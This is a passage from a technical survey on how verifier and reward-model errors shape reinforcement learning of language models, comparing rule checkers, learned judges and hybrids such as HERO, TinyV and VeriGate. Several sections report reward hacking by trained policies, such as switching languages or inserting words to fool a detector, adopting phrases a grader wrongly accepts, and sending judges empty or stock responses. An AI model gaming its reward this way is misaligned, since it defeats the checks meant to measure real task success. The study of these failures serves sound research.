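Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks toward zero, however small $J$ is. If $J$ is zero, the share doesn't change on average, and if $J$ is negative, it grows toward one. In this model, as long as $J$ stays positive, random errors affect how long training takes but not its final result. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the test results for Python problems at random, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when it was negative.

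The equation relies on several assumptions:

- Correct responses occur at least occasionally, so there is something to reinforce.
- Updates are small and follow their average, without clipping or a KL penalty.
- Training lasts as long as necessary.
- Errors depend only on whether a response is right, not on anything else about it.

Real training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning usually means lower accuracy. With a KL penalty, more training may not close the gap, because the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The last assumption is the most problematic, because real graders make mistakes in patterns a policy can learn.

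### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on the problem or the response, as when a checker rejects every answer in a certain format. A policy may learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, but it can't do so with random ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

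To compare these errors, Egashira and colleagues needed a task with a perfect checker that they could then corrupt. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers and trained two models for 500 steps, with a different type of error in each run. The table shows how often a single answer to a new problem was right:

| Error in the training reward | Qwen, 1.7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
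| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Exploitable: accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Exploitable: accepts a word that fits ordinary solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
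| Exploitable: accepts a word that goes with faulty solutions | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. The format error did almost no harm because both models learned to avoid the format. Exploitable errors either stopped learning early or destroyed the ability. For Qwen, the early stops are worse than they appear, because the untrained model already reached 53.3% when it sampled its answers less randomly.

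$J$ can't explain these differences. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a $J$ of 0.5, yet Qwen lost just 3.4 points.

Egashira and colleagues tested the opposite error by having the grader reject every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and $J$ was close to 0. Training started slowly but then succeeded. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

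### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a grader accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and one response in a group of four wrong ones happens to contain it. That response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Without the error, all four would get a reward of 0 and the group would produce no update.

The same phrase earns a reward on every problem, so these updates all push the policy in the same direction. As the phrase becomes more common, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls. Once every response contains the phrase, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so $J$ is 0 and the policy has nothing left to learn from. In the run that accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

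Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on the style of response in which the accepted word normally appears, because the models adopted that style rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. One word came with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, which still gave many right answers, so accuracy only stalled. Accuracy collapsed with the other word because it came with a style in which the model made up the result of a calculation instead of working it out.

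Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They score the rollouts with the perfect checker, compute the usual advantages, and average them over the rollouts that contain the phrase. In the cyclist group, a phrase that appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96, while a phrase that appears only in wrong rollouts has one of −0.58.

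They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Conditional advantage | Share of responses with the phrase before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear in better answers spread even if they were fairly rare at first, and made accuracy level off. Phrases that tended to appear in worse answers disappeared if they were rare, because correct responses outcompeted them, but became dominant if they were more common. At the start of training, the phrase in the last row appeared in about 13% of responses, so the grader's $J$ was about 0.87, close to the rule checker's 0.90 on MATH-500. By the end, the model was repeating its instructions instead of answering.

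A grader with a lower error rate can still produce a worse policy. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy trained with it ended up worse. The one-sided errors probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Whether a reward error harms training also depends on the starting model and on how reliably the loophole works. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the most damaging word, so the error didn't affect it. For the other models, the word stopped being a problem when the grader accepted it only half the time, because correct answers then received more reward on average.

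Occasional true rewards helped less with the worst errors. Errors that had made training plateau only delayed it when the perfect checker was used at one step in ten, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept triggering the error but also learned to give right answers.

### Do real graders behave this way?

Errors built into a test on decimal sums may not resemble the errors real graders make. Gupta and Joshi looked for the same pattern across 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. They conclude that the type of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate determines how much harm the errors do within each of these outcomes. Their examples of collapse include policies that learned to send judges empty responses or stock opening phrases.

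They also identify a middle category of systematic errors that a policy can't easily trigger, such as those caused by weak unit tests for basic Python problems. In the training experiment from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, these tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually won't help the policy pass another's.

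The conclusion fits the evidence well, but it is hard to use for prediction. Often the only way to find out whether a policy can exploit an error is to train it. One can estimate this beforehand from the conditional advantage and the starting frequency, but only for triggers that someone has already thought of, and computing the conditional advantage requires the true rewards. Gupta and Joshi also compare only the direction of the effects, not their size, because the studies differ too much in models and training budgets.

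### Experiments that seem to disagree

Experiments give conflicting results on how much reward error training can tolerate. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards of every response to randomly chosen questions. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.9% with true rewards. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, it still peaked at 72.0%, although $J$ was only 0.2. At 50%, where $J$ is 0, it failed to learn.

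Llama-3.1-8B, however, fell to 0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for only 30% of the questions, where $J$ is 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, but their use of PPO may also have contributed. If every response to a question is wrong and the rewards are reversed, GRPO makes no update, but PPO can reinforce all the responses because its baseline doesn't come from the group. A weaker model has more questions for which every response is wrong.

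In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers. Its accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before falling as its responses grew too long. A model that gains this much without any information about correctness will look robust to almost any reward error, so Qwen's tolerance is weaker evidence about the rewards than it seems.

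Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on Python problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They reversed the results of whole groups at random. The average test score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 0.890 reached without errors for error rates up to 20%, and fell by 2 points at 30%. These figures come from only 90 problems, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

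Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors. Reversing a whole group changes its advantages from $A$ to $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ when $p$ is below one half. A group with identical rewards still produces no update, because reversing all of them leaves them identical. With individual reversals at a 10% rate, 57% of such groups of eight would contain at least one reversed reward, and the resulting update would be pure noise.

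Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier's higher error rate may explain part of the gap, but the two verifiers also made different types of errors.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost less than 5 points on MATH-500 when trained on only wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed the correct answers and kept 12,769 problems, each labeled with a wrong answer that the model itself had produced. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these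 labels than after training on correct ones, and the loss was similar on other mathematics benchmarks.

The policy's average reward was about 2.5 times as high with the wrong labels as with correct ones, because it already tended to give the wrong answers. Fewer wrong labels did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. Methods that correct for random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang gave one the exact error rate.

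The same problem occurs in real data. Of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, 62% contained errors, and correcting them raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With half of the labels wrong, the best method that Zhu and Kang tested lost about 3 points on MATH-500, close to the 3.8-point loss that Lv and colleagues describe as robustness. Lv and colleagues emphasize how much the model still improved, while Zhu and Kang emphasize how much it lost compared with correct labels.

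The errors also differed in design. A wrong label always rewards the same wrong answer, whereas a random reversal favors none in particular. Zhu and Kang went through their problems three times, so each wrong label could harm training repeatedly. In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues report, the policy saw only about a third of their 57,000 questions, so an error had little chance to repeat.

Neither explanation accounts for what happened when Zhu and Kang trained a model with only wrong reference answers. The grader then rejects every correct response, so $J$ can't be positive and accuracy should fall toward zero. Yet when the model gave a single answer, it still scored higher than before training, roughly as high as with a reward for the answer's format alone. When both had several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Something useful must have carried over between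 problems.

### Cheap judges for rubric rewards

Rubric judges make errors that are neither fully random nor easy to classify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most accurate judge also trains the best policy. They trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a different judge each time, and had three leading models grade the results.

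A judge's agreement with these three models helped predict how well the policy trained with it would score, but did not reliably rank the policies. In one medical comparison, the open model GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the three models more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored 0.45. Across all the comparisons, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 1 point below the best available choice, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models.

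Still, some cheap judges harm training. Training with the weakest judge left the smallest Qwen model well below its starting score. Two judges with nearly the same measured agreement can also have opposite effects. On the hard medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model used as its own judge and Gemma 4 26B both had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 0.76 for agreement with the leading models. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while the self-judged policy fell below its starting score.

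The Gemma model was also chosen after the results were known, so its average advantage may not carry over to new tasks. The three leading models graded with the same rubrics that the training judges used, so the test can't detect the damage from incomplete rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The result supports the narrower claim that, for training, a cheap judge can often apply a given rubric nearly as well as an expensive one.

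### Why wrong votes can cancel

Training on wrong labels can still help, perhaps because each update combines many problems. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority-vote rewards with the one that true rewards would have given for the same responses.

They argue from the fact that all problems share the same parameters. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

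The next step is to split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The first part points in the same direction as the true update but is smaller by a fraction $\beta$, which has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. The second part, $E_\perp$, points in an unrelated direction and moves the policy away from where the true update would take it.

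The size of the second part depends on whether the errors share a direction. If 100 errors of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one of them, but if their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel and the sum is only about 10 times as long. The true gradients share a direction because better reasoning on one problem tends to help on others, so as the batch grows, they add up faster than unrelated errors do.

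Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula for the size of the misleading part relative to the true update:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong label. The typical sizes of the errors and the true gradients are $s_e$ and $s_g$, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well the errors and the true gradients, respectively, are aligned across problems. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, the value measured on problems where the vote was right. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), the misleading part is 21% as large as the true update with 256 problems and 7% with 2,560. If the errors are twice as aligned as the true gradients, it is 44% as large with 256 problems and 43% with 2,560, so a larger batch hardly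 helps.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and estimated how well each average update aligned with the update from true rewards. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they are partly opposed. Updates from different problems don't match perfectly even when both use true rewards. The estimate corrects for this noise, so it can slightly exceed 1.

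| Reward | Alignment with the true update |
|---|---|
| True rewards, 20% reversed at random | 1.011 |
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | 0.982 |
| INTUITOR (self-certainty) | 0.902 |
| True rewards, 20% reversed according to length | 0.287 |
| Response length alone | −0.415 |

The two rows with 20% of rewards reversed are the clearest test because they differ only in the pattern of errors. In the second row, the errors fell on the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so they favored shorter responses on every problem. The update lost most of its alignment with the true update. With 31% of rewards reversed in this pattern, it pointed partly away from the true update (−0.129).

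The vote did well because its mistakes were specific to single problems and aligned with each other no more than a random reward's did. The reward model and INTUITOR each had a bias that applied to every problem, so their errors didn't cancel. A version of INTUITOR adjusted for length scored 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models, which fits the earlier finding that confidence rewards barely helped Llama.

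These values describe the update at the start of training, before the policy has adapted to the reward. The reward model's 0.982 shows only that most of what it initially rewards deserves a reward, and does not rule out the hacking that other experiments found later in training.

True rewards also produced a better final policy. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and 84.5% with true rewards. If errors within a single batch were the only problem, doubling the batch should have closed the gap, but it didn't in an earlier comparison.

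Long runs may later collapse partly because errors at different steps are slightly correlated. Over nine steps, they accumulated a little faster than uncorrelated errors would. This difference could matter over hundreds of steps, but Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and only briefly. Their results explain why wrong votes do little harm at first, but not why long runs later collapse.

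### What to expect from each family

Errors in rule-based rewards should mostly slow training somewhat and lower accuracy by a few points. A typical answer checker makes few false positives, and the policy can often learn to avoid false negatives that depend on format. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. A rule with a loophole that works on many problems, such as the train puzzles' label checker, can do more harm, even if its error rate is low before training.

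Model-based rewards are riskier at the same $J$. Their false positives often depend on wording or style, which a policy can exploit on any problem, so the errors add up across a batch and become more frequent as training goes on. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of responses can rule out the worst graders. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Among reasonably accurate graders, accuracy matters less than whether the policy can find a response that they wrongly accept on any problem.

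Among self-rewards, confidence should be less reliable than majority voting, because a preference for confident text affects every problem from the start. Voting should work best on varied problems that the policy sees only once or a few times, because a wrong vote then has little chance to repeat. It becomes dangerous when the policy finds one answer that wins the vote on every problem, as happened with the policy that answered 0 to every science problem. Each problem in the batch then reinforced the same mistake.

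## Combining rule checks with learned rewards

Rule checkers tend to reject correct responses and learned graders tend to accept wrong ones, so each can partly make up for the other. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 750 responses to mathematics problems with awkward answer formats. A rule checker accepted none of the wrong responses but only 68.4% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, scores each response, so what it accepts depends on the pass mark. With a low pass mark, it accepted 91.7% of the correct responses and 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a high pass mark, it accepted 62.4% of the correct responses and 18.1% of the wrong ones, which is worse than the rule checker on both measures.

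The reward model is more useful for ranking. In a typical group with both right and wrong rollouts, it scored a right one above a wrong one 92% of the time. But its ranking was close to chance in 13.7% of the groups.

Rule checks also leave many groups of answers impossible to rank, because every answer in the group gets the same reward. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO training, these shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

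Answer matching also doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasoning that reaches the same answer. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, translated the steps of model-written solutions into formal logic and checked them with a program. The program disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with correct final answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Some of the disproved steps may have been mistranslated, but a reward based only on the final answer can't penalize bad steps in a solution whose answer is correct.

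### Adding the two scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda\, r_{\text{rule}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{learned}}$$

Suppose the weight $\lambda$ on the rule is 0.1, and the learned score lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer with a learned score of 0.38 gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.44. A wrong answer with a learned score of 0.88 gets 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79, so it ranks above the correct answer even though it fails the rule check.

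In general, a wrong answer gets a higher combined reward than a correct one if its learned score is higher by more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, a difference of about 0.11 is enough. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the difference would have to be more than 1, which is impossible on this scale. But many reward models don't limit their scores this way. In one training run by Tao and colleagues, AceMath's average score rose from below 5 to above 40. On that scale, even when $\lambda$ is 0.9, a wrong answer gets the higher combined reward if its learned score is more than 9 points higher.

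Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weighted combination of a rule check and a reward model, giving the rule a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On four benchmarks with easily checked answers, the model averaged between 55.9% and 58.7%, compared with 58.3% when trained with the rule alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for rules to check, it scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the rule alone. Adding the reward model in this way therefore raised either score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

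### Keeping correct answers above wrong ones

A rule-anchored score avoids the ranking problem by giving correct and wrong answers separate ranges. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used an early version, published four months before DeepSeek-R1:

$$r = \sigma(\alpha\, r_m) + (r_v - 1), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward model's score, $r_v$ is 1 if the answer passes the rule check and 0 if it fails, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. For a correct answer, the second term is zero and the reward lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer's reward lies between −1 and 0, so every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. For example, a correct answer with a low score of −4 gets a reward of 0.12, while a wrong answer with a high score of +4 gets −0.12.

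The reward model's ranking within each range is less certain. The Qwen team sampled six responses to each of 618,000 problems, labeled them by checking the final answers, and trained the model by comparing correct responses with wrong ones. The training never compared two correct responses or two wrong ones, so any preference between two correct responses is a by-product of learning to tell right from wrong. The labels don't show that this preference favors better reasoning.

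The choice of problems limited how often the reward model alone determined the training signal. The team kept only problems that its fine-tuned models had solved between 2 and 5 times in 8 attempts, and sampled 32 responses to each during training. If a policy succeeds a quarter of the time, all 32 responses fail in only about one group in 10,000.

### HERO and the size of the gap

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method of Tao and colleagues, keeps the two ranges much further apart. For each problem, it first divides the rollouts into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost exactly 1:

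$$q = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for a rollout, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the rule rejects the rollout} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta q & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Tao and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ for easily checked problems, so rejected rollouts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For other problems, they widened the ranges by setting both constants to 0.1.

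The size of the gap matters because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. In the cyclist group, suppose the reward model gives a score of +4 to one of the two correct rollouts and one of the six wrong ones, and −4 to all the others. The advantages are then:

| Rollout | Answer matching | Weighted sum, 0.1 on the rule | Qwen2.5-Math formula | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high score | +1.73 | +1.88 | +2.11 | +1.84 |
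| Correct, low score | +1.73 | −0.31 | +0.89 | +1.61 |
| Wrong, high score | −0.58 | +1.56 | +0.51 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, low score (five rollouts) | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.70 | −0.61 |

The weighted sum uses the sigmoid of half the score, as the Qwen2.5-Math formula does. The Qwen2.5-Math formula gives the two correct rollouts the highest rewards, but the wrong rollout with the high score still gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. HERO gives that rollout a negative advantage.

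This protection disappears when the rule gives every rollout the same result. Suppose the rule marks all eight rollouts wrong and their reward-model scores are evenly spaced. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels $\alpha$, so the highest-scoring rollout gets an advantage of +1.53 however narrow the range of scores is. This helps if that rollout is correct but ends in "one half", which the rule can't parse. If the reward model scored it highest only for its style, training reinforces that style almost as strongly as it reinforces a correct answer in the cyclist group.

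HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the scores for the problem, $\bar\sigma$ is its running average across problems, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. With limits of 0.5 and 2, a problem with average variation has a weight of 1.25. Tao and colleagues write the final reward as $w \hat r$, but GRPO would cancel this weight too, because all rollouts for a problem share it. The weight can have an effect only if the training code applies it after computing the advantages. Their name for the step, advantage reweighting, suggests that it does. They report that the weighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked benchmarks and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math.

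### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen model separately on three sets of 2,000 problems, one easy for a rule to check, one hard to check, and one an equal mix of both. They compared HERO with its two components and with two model verifiers, general-verifier and a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, prompted to compare each answer with the reference. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 48.2% on the easily checked tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

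| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Rule | general-verifier | Prompted 7B model | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 59.0% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
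| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 53.8% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 56.5% |

HERO came first in every row, beating the best alternative by 3.4 to 3.8 points after training on easily checked problems and by 0.7 to 2.0 points in the other rows. The larger lead with easily checked problems is surprising, since HERO is mainly meant to help where rules fail. With OctoThinker, a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, HERO beat both of its components by at least 2.0 points on average in every setting, and its largest lead, 5.6 points, came instead after training on problems that were hard to check.

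The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. HardVerify-Math has only 250 questions, so its sampling error is about 3 points. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO scored 59.0% on this benchmark and the reward model alone scored 59.2%, so HERO's lead over the reward model on the hard-to-check tests came entirely from the other benchmark. The training problems also differed in more than answer format. Tao and colleagues selected the hard-to-check ones because a model's answers to them failed the rule check, and some of those answers were probably just wrong.

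Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected responses. When the reward model ranked only these and every accepted response got the same reward, the policy still scored 61.4% on the easily checked tests and 68.4% on HardVerify-Math. A 72-billion-parameter reward model did no better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with it scored 0.8 points higher on the easily checked tests and 1.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math.

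The rule matters for stability as well as accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150, while the average reward kept rising. On easily checked problems, accuracy reached about 80% without collapsing. HERO's scores are encouraging, but they don't show whether it would avoid such a collapse during long training on problems where the rule rejects almost every answer.

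### Rechecking what the rule rejects

Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier uses a model to recheck only the responses that a rule rejects. Because the model can only change rewards from 0 to 1, it can correct the rule's false negatives but not its false positives.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a rule checker's rejections are wrong. They sampled four responses to each problem in Big-Math and collected 226,000 that gave an answer in the required format but failed a widely used rule checker. Two large language models both judged 38.5% of these responses to be correct. In a manual review of 200 such cases, the models were right on all but one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer, as when the reference is "any odd number of participants" and the response says "odd". Formatting was the next most common, followed by notation,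 such as an interval in place of an inequality.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it isn't the false-negative rate, which is a share of the correct ones. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses followed the required format, the checker rejected about one correct response in ten.

These errors matter most when they hide the only successes in a group. Early in one training run, the rule marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. So for 15% of the problems, GRPO made no update even though the policy had succeeded.

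Large models are too slow to recheck every rejection during training. Xu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". A version that wrote out its reasoning before judging produced a similarly good policy, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

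Using TinyV added 6% to the time per training step and raised average accuracy by nearly 3 points:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
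| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For the general Qwen model, almost all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems that had caused false negatives. They also trained on such problems, so the gain with an ordinary training set would probably be smaller.

Adding a model verifier to a rule checker can make the reward worse if the model accepts too many wrong responses. An example is a cascade of the rule checker that rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, and the model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The cascade rejects a correct response only when both do, which happens 1.7% of the time if their errors are independent. But it accepts 33.6% of wrong responses, so $J$ falls from 0.90 for the rule checker alone to 0.65. For this cascade to improve $J$, the model would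 have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

A variant that needs less computation rechecks only about a tenth of the rejections to estimate the rule's false-negative rate, which the training algorithm uses to correct the size of its updates. Gupta and Joshi report that this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule reward with real verifiers. However, the correction assumes that false negatives are random, whereas a full cascade can repair a systematic error, such as rejecting every answer written in words.

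### Why better verifiers gain so little

Large gains in verifier accuracy usually improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at grading fixed responses but raised the policy's accuracy by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues' cascade gained 2.3 points on one training set but increased training time by 25.7%.

A rule that rejects a tenth of correct responses at random still has a $J$ of 0.90, so a perfect verifier can add little. A checker's errors also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on different rollouts for the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. If the checker rejects every correct rollout in a group, the policy learns nothing from that problem, but it also isn't pushed away from a correct solution, as it would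 be if the checker rejected one correct rollout and accepted the others.

Policies also adapt to the checker. Gupta and Joshi mention one that learned to box its answers so that Math-Verify could read them. Xu and colleagues found that the difference between the verdicts of the rule and the language models mattered most early in training and narrowed later, so a better verifier may mainly shorten training.

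The benchmark scores may understate the gain from training with TinyV. Xu and colleagues graded every benchmark except HardVerify-Math with the original rule checker. Training with TinyV penalizes a policy less for using answer formats that this checker rejects, so the checker may have marked some of the policy's correct answers wrong.

### A process reward model for groups that all fail

Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate uses the same order but decides for each group of rollouts whether to use the learned model. If a group contains both successes and failures, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO with answer matching. If every rollout fails, a process reward model scores the steps and supplies the advantages. If every rollout succeeds, VeriGate makes no update, because the policy has already solved the problem.

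Each step first gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps in the same rollout:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in the step.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if the policy learns a trick that raises all these sums for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. This protects against a trick that every rollout shares, but it doesn't cover one that only some rollouts use, such as padding, and most hacking begins in only some rollouts.

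The sums also give early steps higher advantages. Suppose every rollout in a failed group has four steps and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The last step gets the largest penalty even though the reward model gave it the same score as the first.

VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also reduced the reward hacking that occurred when the same process reward model was the only reward. The rule probably explains much of this, because it determines the reward whenever at least one rollout in a group succeeds. Rollouts seldom succeed on very hard problems, so the process reward model would determine the reward for about four-fifths of the groups on DAPO-MATH, where its scores match correctness poorly.

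### Letting tests make the final decision

A learned judge can also choose a model's actions before a rule checks the result. *Rubric-Based GRM for Reinforced Fine-Tuning SWE Agents* (2026), from ETH Zurich and ByteDance, applied this to a model that fixes software bugs over many steps. At each step, the model proposed several actions, and a judge that could see the correct fix chose one using a rubric that covered workflow, information gained, strategy and errors. The method kept an attempt only if it passed unit tests at the end. The model then learned to imitate 500 successful attempts, so this was fine-tuning on selected examples rather than reinforcement learning.

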